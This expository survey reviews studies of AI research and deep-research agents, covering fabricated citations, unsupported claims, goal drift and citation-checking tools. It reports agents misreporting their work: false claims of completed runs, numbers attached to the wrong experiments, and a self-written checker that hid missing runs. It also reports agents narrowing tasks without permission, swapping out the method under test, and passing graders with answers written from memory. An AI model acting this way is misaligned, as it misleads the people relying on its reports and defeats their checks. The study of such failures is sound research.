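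The absolute numbers warrant some caution because they depend partly on the judge's instructions. These asked for 25 to 40 separate issues per trajectory, and a script rejected analyses that had too few in any stage. After a rejection, the judge had to report at least five more issues. The average of 16 patterns per run therefore partly reflects how many issues the judge was required to find. The instructions also warned the judge about agents that name a flaw and do nothing about it, which may have raised the count for the most common pattern. Fei and colleagues treat all the rates under cognitive depth as less certain because they require a judgement about the agent's reasoning.

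### Is the fault in the model?

Fei and colleagues attribute the three larger causes to the lack of a "metacognitive loop", meaning that agents do not reliably check results against the evidence, revise what fails or ask whether the method was sound. They attribute this lack to the model rather than the software around it, because the same patterns recur in all eight combinations. Overclaiming, unsupported conclusions, wrong metrics and circular validation are among the ten most common patterns for every model.

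This study cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the harness, because no model ran in more than one harness and six of the eight models shared Claude Code. The agents also worked from a common prompt, which told them to finish by rereading the report as a sceptical reviewer and adding a section that named its weakest point. The prompt did not tell them to revise the report afterwards, so an agent that followed it exactly would name a flaw without fixing it. The recurrence could therefore come from a weakness that all the models share or from a step that all the set-ups lacked.

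Their discussion of the most common pattern fits the second explanation at least as well. They suggest that when an agent has called its result uninterpretable, the system could refuse the report until the result or the claim changes. They make a better case for the model as the cause when an agent never thinks of a second hypothesis, because the log then contains nothing for an outside check to catch. But they tested no interventions, and they say it remains open whether changes to the surrounding system could close the gap.

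The counts do support a narrower conclusion. When the harness is the same, fabrication still varies proportionally more between models than unsupported claims do. Among the six models in Claude Code, combined hits for invented evidence, results, methods and citations range from 34 for Opus 4.8 to 105 for Qwen3.7-Max, while those for the five main kinds of unsupported claim range from 288 to 350. A team that upgrades its model can expect fewer invented numbers, but about as many conclusions that its experiments do not establish.

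### Failures in cited reports

Deep research agents run few experiments, so their failures need other categories. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) presents DEFT, a taxonomy of 14 failure types in three groups: reasoning, retrieval and generation. The team, from the Chinese phone maker OPPO, built it from about 1,000 reports. Five language models from different companies independently proposed failure concepts, which limits any one model's influence. The team merged and pruned these to 51 concepts, then reduced them to the final 14 with help from three human experts.

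Generation accounts for over 39% of the failures, and the team singles out fabricated content that sounds professional. Retrieval accounts for over 32%, mainly because agents combine and check their evidence poorly. Reasoning accounts for the rest. The systems, all from 2025, include the deep research versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini and Perplexity, along with Kimi K2 and open-source agents such as WebThinker and OpenManus.

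DEFT turns the number of errors E in each group into a score over the 100 tasks:

score = 100 × cos(E/100 × 90°).

The scoring is lenient when there are few errors, since 29 errors still give a score of 90. Kimi K2's scores correspond to 23 errors in reasoning and 87 in generation. An agent can evidently understand a task well and still fill its report with unsupported material.

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, look at the steps before the report. They treat a run as repeated loops of planning, searching and summarising, and they split it into single claims, single actions and the separate requirements of the user's question. Their taxonomy, PING, has four categories:

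- **Propagation:** the agent plans an action on the basis of an earlier hallucinated claim. The score is the share of all actions for which this is true.
- **Intent:** the agent's actions depart from the question, or it never addresses one of the user's requirements. The score adds the share of deviating actions to the share of neglected requirements.
- **Noise-induced:** the agent retrieves relevant evidence and does not use it.
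- **Grounding:** a claim has no support in anything the agent retrieved (fabrication), or the cited document does not support it (misattribution). The score is the share of all claims with either fault.

The noise score needs a little more arithmetic. Software sorts the retrieved passages into groups with similar content and ranks the groups by relevance to the question. Each ignored group then adds a penalty:

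penalty = size of the group × number of less relevant groups the agent did use ÷ relevance rank.

If an agent ignores the second-ranked group, which contains six passages, but uses three lower-ranked groups, the penalty is 6 × 3 ÷ 2 = 9. Dividing the sum of the penalties by the worst possible sum gives a score between 0 and 1. A high score means the agent ignored good evidence and used worse evidence instead, which can happen even if every sentence in its report is true.

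Zhan and colleagues tested deep research products from Google, OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen and xAI, along with Salesforce's open-source agent, citing 2025 releases of all six. Between 9.8% (Perplexity) and 15.1% (xAI's Grok) of claims were fabricated, and between 7.5% (OpenAI) and 21.4% (Salesforce) were misattributed. Under 4% of actions departed from the question, but Salesforce's agent left 28.5% of the users' requirements unaddressed, compared with 4.2% for OpenAI's. These figures are not typical of everyday use, because 75 of the 100 questions were those on which two other agents had hallucinated most, and the other 25 had been altered so that they had no answer.

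An agent's score on unanswerable questions can be misleading on its own. Salesforce's agent correctly declined 80% of them but got none of the 25 answerable short questions right. Gemini declined none of the unanswerable questions.

PING would also partly miss the drift in the earlier hospital manager example. It counts a requirement as addressed if any action in the run dealt with it. The agent's first searches included "over 65", so PING would not count the age limit as neglected, even though the search that produced the finding had dropped it. The separate test for deviating actions might catch that search.

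Zhan and colleagues name propagation as a major cause of failure, although fewer than 2% of actions were built on earlier hallucinations. They base the claim about propagation on a different measurement, which also links false claims to each other whenever a later one follows logically from an earlier one. In Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that started such chains came in the first third of the run. But one false claim can follow from another without being caused by it, for example if the agent misread the same page twice. Their evidence that agents favour early material is more direct, because all the systems they plotted used fewer and fewer of the retrieved passages as the run went on.

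### Tracing a bad citation to its origin

Many deep research systems divide the work among several agents. Searchers condense web pages, researchers write notes from the condensed text, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into a report. A citation can go wrong at any handover. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) describe a way to find out at which handover an error occurred in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*.

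The method starts with the finished report. A model, GPT-5 mini, picks out the sentences that need a citation and checks whether the cited pages support them. It compares each web address with the log of pages the system retrieved, so an invented address counts as no citation. For every sentence that fails, it tests the agent that wrote the report against only the material which that agent received:

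1. The model extracts every passage in the agent's input that supports the sentence. If the passages together do not support it fully, the error is a hallucination.
2. It sets aside passages that carry no citation. If the remaining ones no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited input.
3. It looks for citations on the sentence itself. If there are none, the error is uncited output.
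4. It keeps only the input passages whose citations all appear on the sentence. If these do not support it, the citations are insufficient.

The first step the agent fails determines the verdict. If the agent passes all four, the model repeats the test on the agent that wrote the supporting passage, and keeps working backward until it finds an error or reaches an original web page.

Suppose three agents had produced the sentence "Text reminders cut missed appointments by 30% (Harlow 2021)" from the earlier example. The orchestrator passes because it copied the claim and the citation from the researcher's note. The researcher fails at the first step because its input supports only the claim that missed appointments fell after the clinic began sending reminders, not that the reminders caused the drop. The error is the researcher's, although a reader of the report would see only the orchestrator's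 sentence.

Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to three open-source systems that led a public ranking in May 2026. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the cited sources supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation. The figure was 28.5% in MS-Agent and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit.

AI-Q's researcher made mistakes in 70.8% of its sampled sentences and its orchestrator in only 30.9%, but the method traced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator. This is partly because many of the researcher's notes never reach the report, and partly because the method works backwards from the report and stops at the first agent it finds at fault. If the researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method records only the missing citation and attributes it to the orchestrator. The orchestrator's share is therefore best read as the share of errors it contributed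 to, some of which may have begun earlier.

About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, and the rest were citation faults. Some of MS-Agent's citations pointed to the system's internal notes instead of a source. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, often a precise statistic attached to a source that did not contain it. TrajectoryKit runs every role on a small model, gpt-oss-20b, while MS-Agent and AI-Q both use a frontier model as the orchestrator (GPT-5 in MS-Agent). TrajectoryKit's high share of hallucinations is consistent with Fei and colleagues' finding that weaker models fabricate more, though here too the systems differ in more than their models.

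Agents that condensed one document at a time were the most reliable, with error rates between 0.9% and 14.9%. AI-Q's searcher got 62.0% of its sentences wrong when it summarised all the results of a search together. Hirsch and colleagues tried two fixes on AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator excerpts from single pages instead of the researcher's notes, and the other told it not to use uncited information. Each raised the share of supported sentences from 64.5% to about 70%, but the standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so these gains could be due to chance.

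### Experiments that do not answer the question

When an agent runs an experiment on an open question, nobody knows the right answer in advance. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) therefore asks agents to rediscover published findings. Its 30 main tasks come from 2024 and 2025 conference papers about the behaviour of language models. The agent receives the research question and the data, but not the original experiment's design or result. A model then splits the agent's conclusion and the published one into single claims and compares them.

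The runs took place mainly in August 2025, so the scores are now dated. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 did best, scoring 46.7 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of its claims that were correct with the share of published claims it found. Codex with GPT-5 scored 41.9, and the open-source harness OpenHands scored 37.9 with GPT-5 and 31.9 with o4-mini. The distribution of errors is more informative than the scores. Most errors arose when the agent planned the experiment or drew its conclusion, rather than when it wrote or ran the code.

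In one task, agents had to test whether language models show racial bias in medicine. In the original study, the researchers first removed every indication of race from the clinical notes, then added back a single racial label and compared the models' predictions. All four agents skipped the removal and inserted racial labels into notes that still contained other clues to the patient's background, so their comparisons could not isolate the effect of race. Two agents scored zero, and none scored above 34.2.

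Scoring against a published finding could penalise an agent for discovering something else that is true. Wang and colleagues therefore sorted the claims that were scored as wrong. Between 76% and 95% contradicted the published finding or had nothing to do with the question, and at most 11% were plausible alternatives.

*OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, October 2026) tested much newer models on 97 bioinformatics projects. Each project has several subtasks, given to the agent one at a time in a single session, and later ones often depend on earlier answers. The 12 models were Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Grok 4.3, Grok 4.6, Kimi K3, MiniMax-M3, Muse-Spark 1.1, Qwen3.7-Max, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without feedback on their answers, their average scores ranged from 0.43 (Grok 4.3) to 0.57 (Opus 5) out of 1.

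Every model scored 0.06 to 0.12 lower on the second subtask than on the first, and scores mostly stayed below the starting level afterwards. Drift could explain this pattern, but so could harder later subtasks or early mistakes that spoiled later answers.

A judge described each failed attempt from a sample of 150 subtasks, and software clustered similar descriptions. The clusters cover 42% of the failures, and most of the rest were unlike any other. For every model except Grok 4.3, in 37% to 55% of the clustered failures the agent submitted more than the subtask required, such as a fixed number of top genes for every group. In another 22% to 34%, the agent replaced the stated criterion with its own. For example, some agents tested only candidate genes they had listed themselves instead of the whole dataset.

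Substitutions like these can happen in a single step, so they fit the definition of drift only loosely. Together with the AutoResearch counts, they suggest that agents more often replace the question at the outset than drift from it gradually. Reminding an agent of the original question late in a long run would do little to fix an early substitution.

Some agents also collect evidence and then fail to use it. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports on a study that N. M. Anoop Krishnan, Kevin Jablonka and colleagues posted in April 2026. Agents worked on chemistry problems, such as identifying the substances in an unknown solution, by calling tools that simulated experiments or operated real laboratory equipment. The researchers annotated every step of 619 tasks. In 68% of the tasks the agent ignored evidence at least once, and in 53% it made a claim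 without evidence. When evidence contradicted an agent's view, the agent changed its output in response only 26% of the time.

The study used three language models, which Science News does not name. None was a reasoning model, the kind trained to work through a problem in steps, so the percentages may not apply to current agents. However, Fei and colleagues tested eight newer models and found that seven still ignored counterevidence in more than half of their runs.

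### Right answers without the analysis behind them

An agent can also reach the correct answer without doing the research. Fei and colleagues found success for the wrong reason in 350 of their 800 trajectories. In one task, the agent had to learn the solution of a differential equation from training data, but the instructions happened to state the exact solution. The agent submitted that formula without reading the data, and its error was close to zero.

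In another run, Opus 4.8 calculated that a molecular model favoured one of two mirror-image products, while a control model favoured neither. Its own review included the caveat that the way the calculation sampled the molecules guaranteed a result of zero for the control, which made the comparison partly circular. The final conclusion omitted this caveat, and the automated score was a perfect 1.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro received the same score for a report that described a cross-check of 44 catalogued items, although the code contained no such catalogue.

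Shaked and Nagisetty found that some agents wrote whole answers from memory instead of analysing the data. This accounted for half of Grok 4.3's grouped failures and at most 7% of any other model's. They examined only failed attempts, so it is unknown how many answers written from memory passed. Correct ones would have earned full marks, because the graders read the answer file and not the analysis.

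### What a source lookup can and cannot catch

The taxonomies divide the same behaviour differently. The table matches their main categories to the three failures defined earlier. Many matches are approximate, partly because several of these studies use "hallucination" or "fabrication" for any unsupported claim, even a true one.

| Study | Fabrication | Unsupported claims | Drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
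| Fei and colleagues | Invented evidence, results, methods and citations | Conclusions the method cannot support; code that differs from the stated method; overclaiming; flaws found and left | Goal drift; wrong metric, if chosen during the run |
| OPPO team (DEFT) | Fabricated professional-sounding content | Poor checking and integration of evidence | Some planning failures |
| Zhan and colleagues (PING) | Grounding: some fabricated claims | Grounding: other fabricated claims and misattribution; propagation | Intent: deviating actions and neglected requirements |
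| Hirsch and colleagues | Some hallucinations | Other hallucinations; all three citation errors | No category |
| Wang and colleagues | No category | Contradictory and overgeneralised claims | Departures from the goal or method; unrelated claims |
| Shaked and Nagisetty | Placeholder output; some answers from memory | Other answers from memory | The agent's own criterion or procedure; too many or too few results |
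| Science News | No category | Ignored evidence; claims without evidence | No category |

PING's noise-induced category does not fit the table, because an agent can overlook good evidence and still write a report without a single false or unsupported sentence. Most engineering faults do not fit the table either.

Looking up and reading the cited sources could expose every error that Hirsch and colleagues count, as well as PING's misattributed claims. In research that includes experiments, this check would catch a much smaller share of errors. It could catch three of the 45 AutoResearch patterns: invented or untraceable evidence, invented methods or citations, and sources that do not support the claim. Together they make up 675 of the 12,712 hits, or about 5%. The share it could catch is lower still, because some of those hits concern invented methods, which no library catalogue lists.

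Comparing the report with the agent's own files would catch more. The five main kinds of unsupported claim account for another 20% of the hits, and in many of those hits the code or logs contradict the report.

Neither check would have helped with the experiment on racial bias. Even if all its citations were real and every number in the report matched a file, the conclusion would be unsound because the clinical notes contained other clues to race. To notice that, a reviewer has to ask whether the experiment could have answered the question.

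## Case studies of agents running whole research projects

A reader who follows the logs of a single project from the first idea to the finished paper can see, for example, that an agent changed its method right after a timeout and gave slow training as the reason. None of the three case studies below repeated a project without its safeguards, so they cannot show what a safeguard contributed. The largest study covers 135 papers, but these address only 15 research problems.

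### Four attempts with a pipeline of six agents

In *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried to take four machine-learning ideas from proposal to finished paper with as little human help as possible. Six agents, all running Gemini 2.5 Pro, proposed ideas, turned them into testable hypotheses, planned experiments, evaluated the output, decided what to revise after a failure and outlined the paper. Claude Code wrote and ran the experiments and drafted the text.

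The projects had several grounding measures from the start. Each project had a shared folder for its idea, plan, code, logs and results, and the agents could search the web. The plan files named the libraries and data to use, and the evaluation agent checked whether each experiment had carried out its hypothesis. Three of the four projects still failed, and Trehan and Chopra describe six failure modes.

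| Failure mode | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Bias toward training data | The coding agent kept returning to an abandoned game library after instructions to use another one |
| Implementation drift | It replaced the planning method under test with a simpler one when training ran too slowly |
| Loss of memory and context | It made up training settings instead of looking them up in the plan |
| Overexcitement | It declared a hypothesis "successfully validated" after an experiment with placeholder rewards |
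| Too little domain knowledge | The plan combined a task that needs continuous controls with a baseline for discrete inputs |
| Weak scientific taste | The plan tested a method with one random seed, in a game too easy to tell it apart from the baseline |

The drift occurred in a project that combined a world model with a tree search. A world model is a network that predicts how an environment will respond to an action, and a tree search uses such predictions to compare sequences of actions before choosing one. The hypothesis was that training the two together would make the world model most accurate where planning depends on it.

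Claude Code first wrote a simplified version of the tree search, which contained a mathematical error and could handle only one situation at a time, although the training loop passed it whole batches. After an hour, the run had completed less than 1% of its training steps, and it kept hitting the cloud service's time limits. Claude Code then rewrote the script around actor-critic learning, a standard method that needs no tree search. It wrote in its log that the new version kept the project's core idea and was "vastly more efficient".

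Each change had a plausible reason, but together they removed the tree search that the experiment was supposed to test. The method's name still included "tree search". The evaluation agent caught this only after the run was over, and called the name "a misnomer". It also pointed out that the new method and the baseline had both scored almost perfectly, so the experiment could not have tested the hypothesis anyway.

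The evaluation agent also caught the placeholder rewards. Claude Code had rebuilt a well-known baseline for that project and accidentally set its rewards to zero, so part of the system had nothing to learn from. The baseline scored 95% below its published results, which made comparisons with it meaningless.

The fourth project tried to detect jailbreaks by asking a model the same thing several times and treating widely varying answers as a warning sign. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. When the method missed most of them, the revision agent turned the project into a study of why it fails. The resulting paper got into Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions.

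The automatic checks were not enough even here. The evaluation agent did not flag degenerate output until a person stepped in, and the first drafts played down serious limitations. Trehan and Chopra went through the text with Claude Code twice, the second time to tone down its claims.

They draw four pieces of design advice from these attempts:

- Keep technical details such as library names out of the early stages, because models tend to fix on outdated ones.
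- Verify the work at every stage, using raw logs and data instead of the agent's summary of them.
- Plan for failure by splitting the coding into small tasks and testing code before running it in full.
- Log everything, including a record of decisions and changed files that later sessions add to but never overwrite.

The advice about raw logs has the most direct support, because Trehan and Chopra traced several false reports of success to evaluations that relied on the coding agent's own report files. The rest of the advice is harder to assess because they changed the pipeline as they went along and ran no ablations. They also chose the fourth idea because it looked feasible. It needed data analysis rather than a new model architecture, which may explain its success better than any change to the pipeline.

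### Two unpublished questions and six days

The Lossfunk pipeline used 2025 models and very simple tools. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave a newer model far more resources. In their "shadow evaluation", an agent takes on the central question of a paper that is not yet public, so it cannot look up the answer. The paper's authors, who have already spent months on the question, then review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission.

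They used two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The Personas paper examined whether changes to a language model's weights can separate and control its personality traits. The TabPFN paper was about models that make predictions from tables of data. It called for a detector that raises an alarm when new data differ from the old in a way that makes the predictions less accurate.

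Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question in a harness called OpenClaw. Each run had six days, $3,000 for model use and separate credits for computing. The agent could launch subagents (helper agents with their own context) and was told to double-check the subagents' work. One subagent acted as a referee and saw only the finished paper and a review form. The agent also had three outside AI reviewing tools, a research log and live figures for its remaining time and money. It was not allowed to write the paper during the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged that it had explored enough.

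The agents completed the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, giving the Personas paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1. Kirgis and colleagues identify five failure modes in the logs: the agents misjudged what makes research publishable, responded to criticism without new ideas, failed to backtrack from dead ends, used their resources poorly and drifted from their instructions.

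The agent in the Personas run drifted from its plan to spend 42 hours exploring and to evaluate three methods. After five hours, it had some positive results from the first method, so it dropped the other two. In both runs, the agents acknowledged the exploration rules early on but later ignored them. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, which would have disqualified them at NeurIPS. One agent never used its only credit for the best outside reviewing tool.

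Kirgis and colleagues attribute the drift to instructions getting lost when the harness compacts a long history. Judging from the logs, session resets could also explain it. A bug in OpenClaw forced the team to reset the session 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of its context each time. The team doubts that the resets mattered much because both runs failed in similar ways, but two runs are too few to be sure.

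The failure to backtrack is clearest in the TabPFN run. Within 14 hours, the agent had considered six approaches and rejected them all after small tests. With more than 100 hours left, it decided to write a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, rather than look for a seventh approach or test one of the six properly. The paper went through ten rounds of AI review and revision, and every one ended in a "weak reject". The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. It finished with 59% of its model budget unspent.

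The AI referee had found the central flaw, writing that negative results for six hand-designed statistics do "not establish no advantage" for the approach in general. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, made the same objection and called the conclusion "a huge leap". In the AutoResearch logs, too, the most common failure was that an agent found a flaw and left it in place. Here the agent had days to fix the flaw, but the set-up required a paper and gave the agent no way to report that it had failed, which may have encouraged it to present the failure as a finding.

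Other checks worked better. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught all five before they reached a final draft. When a late experiment in the TabPFN run seemed to reverse the main finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Kirgis and colleagues found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in either run, and Nguyen praised the TabPFN paper's honest account of its limitations. The checks may well have kept invented results out of the papers, but they did not stop an agent from drawing a conclusion its real results did not support.

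The team repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to test whether OpenClaw had caused the problems. This agent also ran experiments that were too small and produced nothing new, although it did find a real dataset of the right kind. Unlike the first agent, it spent its budget too quickly, using the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving too little for the paper.

The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own answers to the questions. Some of the core team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. But the AI referee did not accept either paper in any of its 15 reviews, so the low marks did not come only from the human reviewers.

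### 135 papers for national laboratory scientists

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) tested whether agents could follow a scientist's own research direction. The team, led from Carnegie Mellon University, recruited ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories. For 15 of their papers, the scientists proposed follow-up studies that nobody had published and stated what a successful one would have to achieve. Claude Opus 5 turned these proposals and criteria into task descriptions and marking schemes, and the scientists made 112 edits to them.

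Nine agents each wrote 15 papers on subjects such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. They ran on four Claude models (Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5), two GPT models (GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) and three open-weight models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3). Most ran in the harness built by their model's developer.

The agents had the original paper with its code and data, web access and no time limit. The task description stated all the marking conditions, including the rule that every number in the paper must trace to a log entry. When an agent ended its session, the harness restarted it and had it review its own work, up to five times or until the agent judged the work complete.

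GPT-6 Astra then graded each submission four times, with access to the paper, code and logs. A submission had to pass three tests: integrity (the paper is an honest account of the work), completeness (all the required files are there) and sufficiency (the work meets the scientist's conditions for success). To pass a test, it had to satisfy every item in at least three of the four gradings.

None of the 135 papers passed all three tests, and 114 failed on integrity. The other 21 came from GPT-6 Astra (11), GPT-5.6 Sol (6) and Claude Opus 5.5 (4). Only one submission was complete, and none met all of the scientist's conditions for success. The table lists the kinds of integrity defects, and many papers had more than one.

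| Integrity defect | Papers |
| --- | --- |
| Paper does not match the code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 85 |
| False claims of completed work | 68 |
| Use of held-out test data during development | 23 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
| Misreported baseline results | 15 |
| Hard-coded results passed off as computed | 2 |

The figure of 114 depends on a very strict standard, since a paper failed if even one item did. In *Beyond fabrication*, a separate group (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) analysed the individual verdicts and found that about a fifth of the integrity items had failed (469 of 2,376). Some of the failures were minor. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten repeated runs when there had been nine.

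The figure also depends on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions, 12 passed on integrity instead of 6. Both judges rated the OpenAI agents highest on integrity, so GPT-6 Astra's high mark for its own papers is probably not just bias. The original scientists also reviewed some of the papers, but they assessed scientific quality, not whether the papers matched the logs.

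### Real numbers attached to the wrong runs

A number that contradicts the evidence may be invented, or it may be a real result the agent attached to the wrong experiment. To distinguish the two, Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions by hand. After excluding chosen settings and extraction errors, they found 53 numbers that lacked support. Of these, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and six did not appear in the files at all. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, they estimated that about four in five unsupported numbers were real but misattributed.

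One paper reported an accuracy of 0.9992 for its new method, but that was the baseline's accuracy. Another said a method increased the number of quantum operations by a factor of 1.57, but the only 1.57 in the files was the time in seconds that a step had taken. These are unsupported claims rather than fabrications. Even the six missing numbers may be genuine, because an agent can calculate a value without saving it.

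This split probably understates fabrication, because the sample included only numbers with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent. Leaving out whole numbers excluded some claims about work nobody did, such as a false claim to have run ten repetitions instead of nine.

A simple program that searches the agent's files for each reported number would have accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that also compares the words around a number with the labels in the result file. It certified 85 of the numbers in the sample, and human labelers agreed on 78 of them. But it could certify only about a quarter of all the results, and most of the rest were also traceable, so a missing certificate is not evidence of an error. The researchers suggest that agents insert values directly from the result files instead of retyping them.

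### How missing work got past the agents' own checks

Lee and colleagues read 64 of the trajectories by hand to find out why the rules and repeated self-reviews had not prevented these defects. In 58, the agent had checked its own work too leniently. In 34, it had recognised a problem and carried on instead of fixing it, and in 21 it had reduced the scope of the task without permission.

One agent, running Claude Fable 5, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, 6 and 7. The script that launched the experiments included them only at setting 7. The agent then wrote a program to check that every run had finished, but the program took its list of runs from the launch script instead of the original plan. It reported 41 of 41 runs complete and could not detect the four missing ones. The agent trusted that result in its later reviews.

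A list taken from the original plan would have exposed the gap. The task descriptions required records that would allow such comparisons, such as a dated plan written before the evaluation and a log for each training run. But 128 of the 135 submissions had missing or inadequate files or records, and the harness did not block submissions that lacked them. It also did not enforce the rule that every number must trace to a log.

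All nine agents worked under the same rules, so the study cannot show whether the rules prevented any defects. GPT-6 Astra's 11 passes show that an agent can follow them. Papers from an agent's longer runs were no better than those from its shorter ones.

Some of the failures Lee and colleagues count are not grounding problems. GPT-5.6 Sol was developing a new way to model the forces between atoms. After many attempts to improve its method, it acknowledged that the method still missed a main target and did worse than the baseline on all three additional materials. It then stopped development and wrote a paper that reported these shortfalls. The scientist did not get the better method they had asked for, but checking the paper's claims against the logs would give no reason to reject it, because it reported the failed attempt accurately.

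## Experiments on retrieval and citation checking

Citation checks are easier to test in experiments than the safeguards in the case studies, because a lookup usually gives a clear answer.

### The steps of a citation check

A full citation check goes from the entry in the reference list to the passage that is supposed to support the sentence. Some steps are deterministic (the same input always gives the same result), while others require judgement from a model or a person.

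| Step | What happens | Deterministic or judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extract the reference | Software finds the reference list and splits each entry into title, authors, year and so on | Deterministic for structured lists; a PDF usually needs a trained model |
| Resolve the identifier | A script requests the web address or DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) and records whether it leads anywhere | Deterministic |
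| Match title and authors | A script compares the reference with the closest record in a database | Deterministic, once someone has decided how much difference to allow |
| Open the source | The harness fetches the page or full text | Deterministic, but paywalls can block it |
| Find the passage | A search picks out the text that bears on the sentence | Keyword search is deterministic; recognising a paraphrase needs a model |
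| Judge support | A model or person decides whether the passage establishes the sentence | Judgement |
| Repair or delete | The agent corrects the reference, rewrites the sentence, finds another source or removes the citation | A script can delete; most repairs need judgement |

In the hospital example, Petersen 2022 matches nothing in any database, so a script could delete it. Harlow 2021 passes every step until someone has to judge whether the article supports the word "cut". The article does support a weaker sentence, so it would be better for the agent to keep the citation and write that missed appointments fell by 30% at one clinic after it introduced reminders and extended its opening hours.

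The results for the three tools described next (urlhealth, HalluCiteChecker and CiteAudit) cover whether citations exist and whether their bibliographic details are correct. None of the tools checks whether a source supports the claim it is cited for.

### Dead and invented web addresses

Deep research agents mostly cite web pages. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested about 23,000 web addresses from the answers ten commercial systems gave to 100 research questions. The systems were from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and dated from 2024 and 2025.

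Real pages often disappear, so a dead link is not necessarily an invented one. The researchers' software requested each address and counted it as dead if the server did not respond or returned any error other than 403, which usually means that a site is blocking automated visitors. It then searched for each dead address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. An archived copy from any date showed that the page had once existed. If there was no copy, the researchers classed the address as invented.

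By this test, between 3.0% and 13.3% of each system's addresses were invented. The table gives the figures for five of the ten systems.

| System | Addresses | Dead | Of all addresses, invented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
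| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent more URLs than models that run a single search (10.7% against 4.8%). But they tested only two deep research agents, and nearly three quarters of the agents' combined URLs came from Gemini's. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share of its URLs than six of the eight search models did. Most of its dead links had archived copies, as one would expect if it had retrieved pages through a slightly outdated index. None of the dead links from GPT-4o mini and three other OpenAI search models had archived copies, so these models may have been writing URLs instead of copying them from search results, though each supplied only 300 to 400 URLs.

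The researchers call their estimates lower bounds, mainly because they left out links they could not classify. But real pages that the Wayback Machine never copied count as invented, which raises the estimates, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

### Giving agents a link checker

Rao and colleagues turned the procedure into urlhealth, an 83-line program that labels an address as live, dead with an archived copy, probably invented, or unknown. They gave three models the tool and 435 questions from experts in many fields, and let the models check their links and replace bad ones over several rounds. The dead links in this table include invented addresses and real pages that have disappeared.

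| Model | Dead links without the tool | Dead links with the tool | Links the tool could not classify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

These are large reductions, but the remaining rates are probably higher than they look. Rao and colleagues opened 600 unclassified links from an earlier run in a real browser and found 11% of them dead. If a similar share of the unclassified links here is dead, that adds another 1% to 2% of each model's links.

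The tool's effectiveness also depended on the model using it. In a preliminary test, the much smaller GPT-5 nano called the checker, received the warnings and then proposed the same bad addresses again, in some cases through 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final links did not work. The same failure was the most common one in the logs that Fei and colleagues studied. A harness could avoid it by running the check itself and withholding any address that fails. Rao and colleagues suggest a stricter rule that an agent may cite only pages it has visited, which a harness could enforce by comparing each cited address with its log of fetched pages.

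Nobody checked whether the replacement pages supported the claims. An agent can satisfy urlhealth by swapping a dead link for any page that loads.

### Checking bibliographic references

References to papers often come without a web address, so a checker has to match the title. *HALLUCITECHECKER* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) presents a tool that does this offline on an ordinary laptop. The tool is meant for peer reviewers, and conferences often forbid them to upload manuscripts or use generative AI. It extracts the reference list from a PDF, and a small neural network labels the parts of each entry. A script then searches three databases of computer science and related papers for a title with a similarity of at least 0.9.

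Xu and colleagues used the same edit-based score and cutoff in their audit, but an invented title can pass this check. Suppose a real paper is called "Text reminders and missed appointments in young adults" and an agent cites "Text reminders and missed appointments in older adults". Changing "older" to "young" takes five edits in a title of 54 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 5/54, or about 0.91, and the invented reference passes. Raising the cutoff would catch it but would also flag more genuine titles with typing errors.

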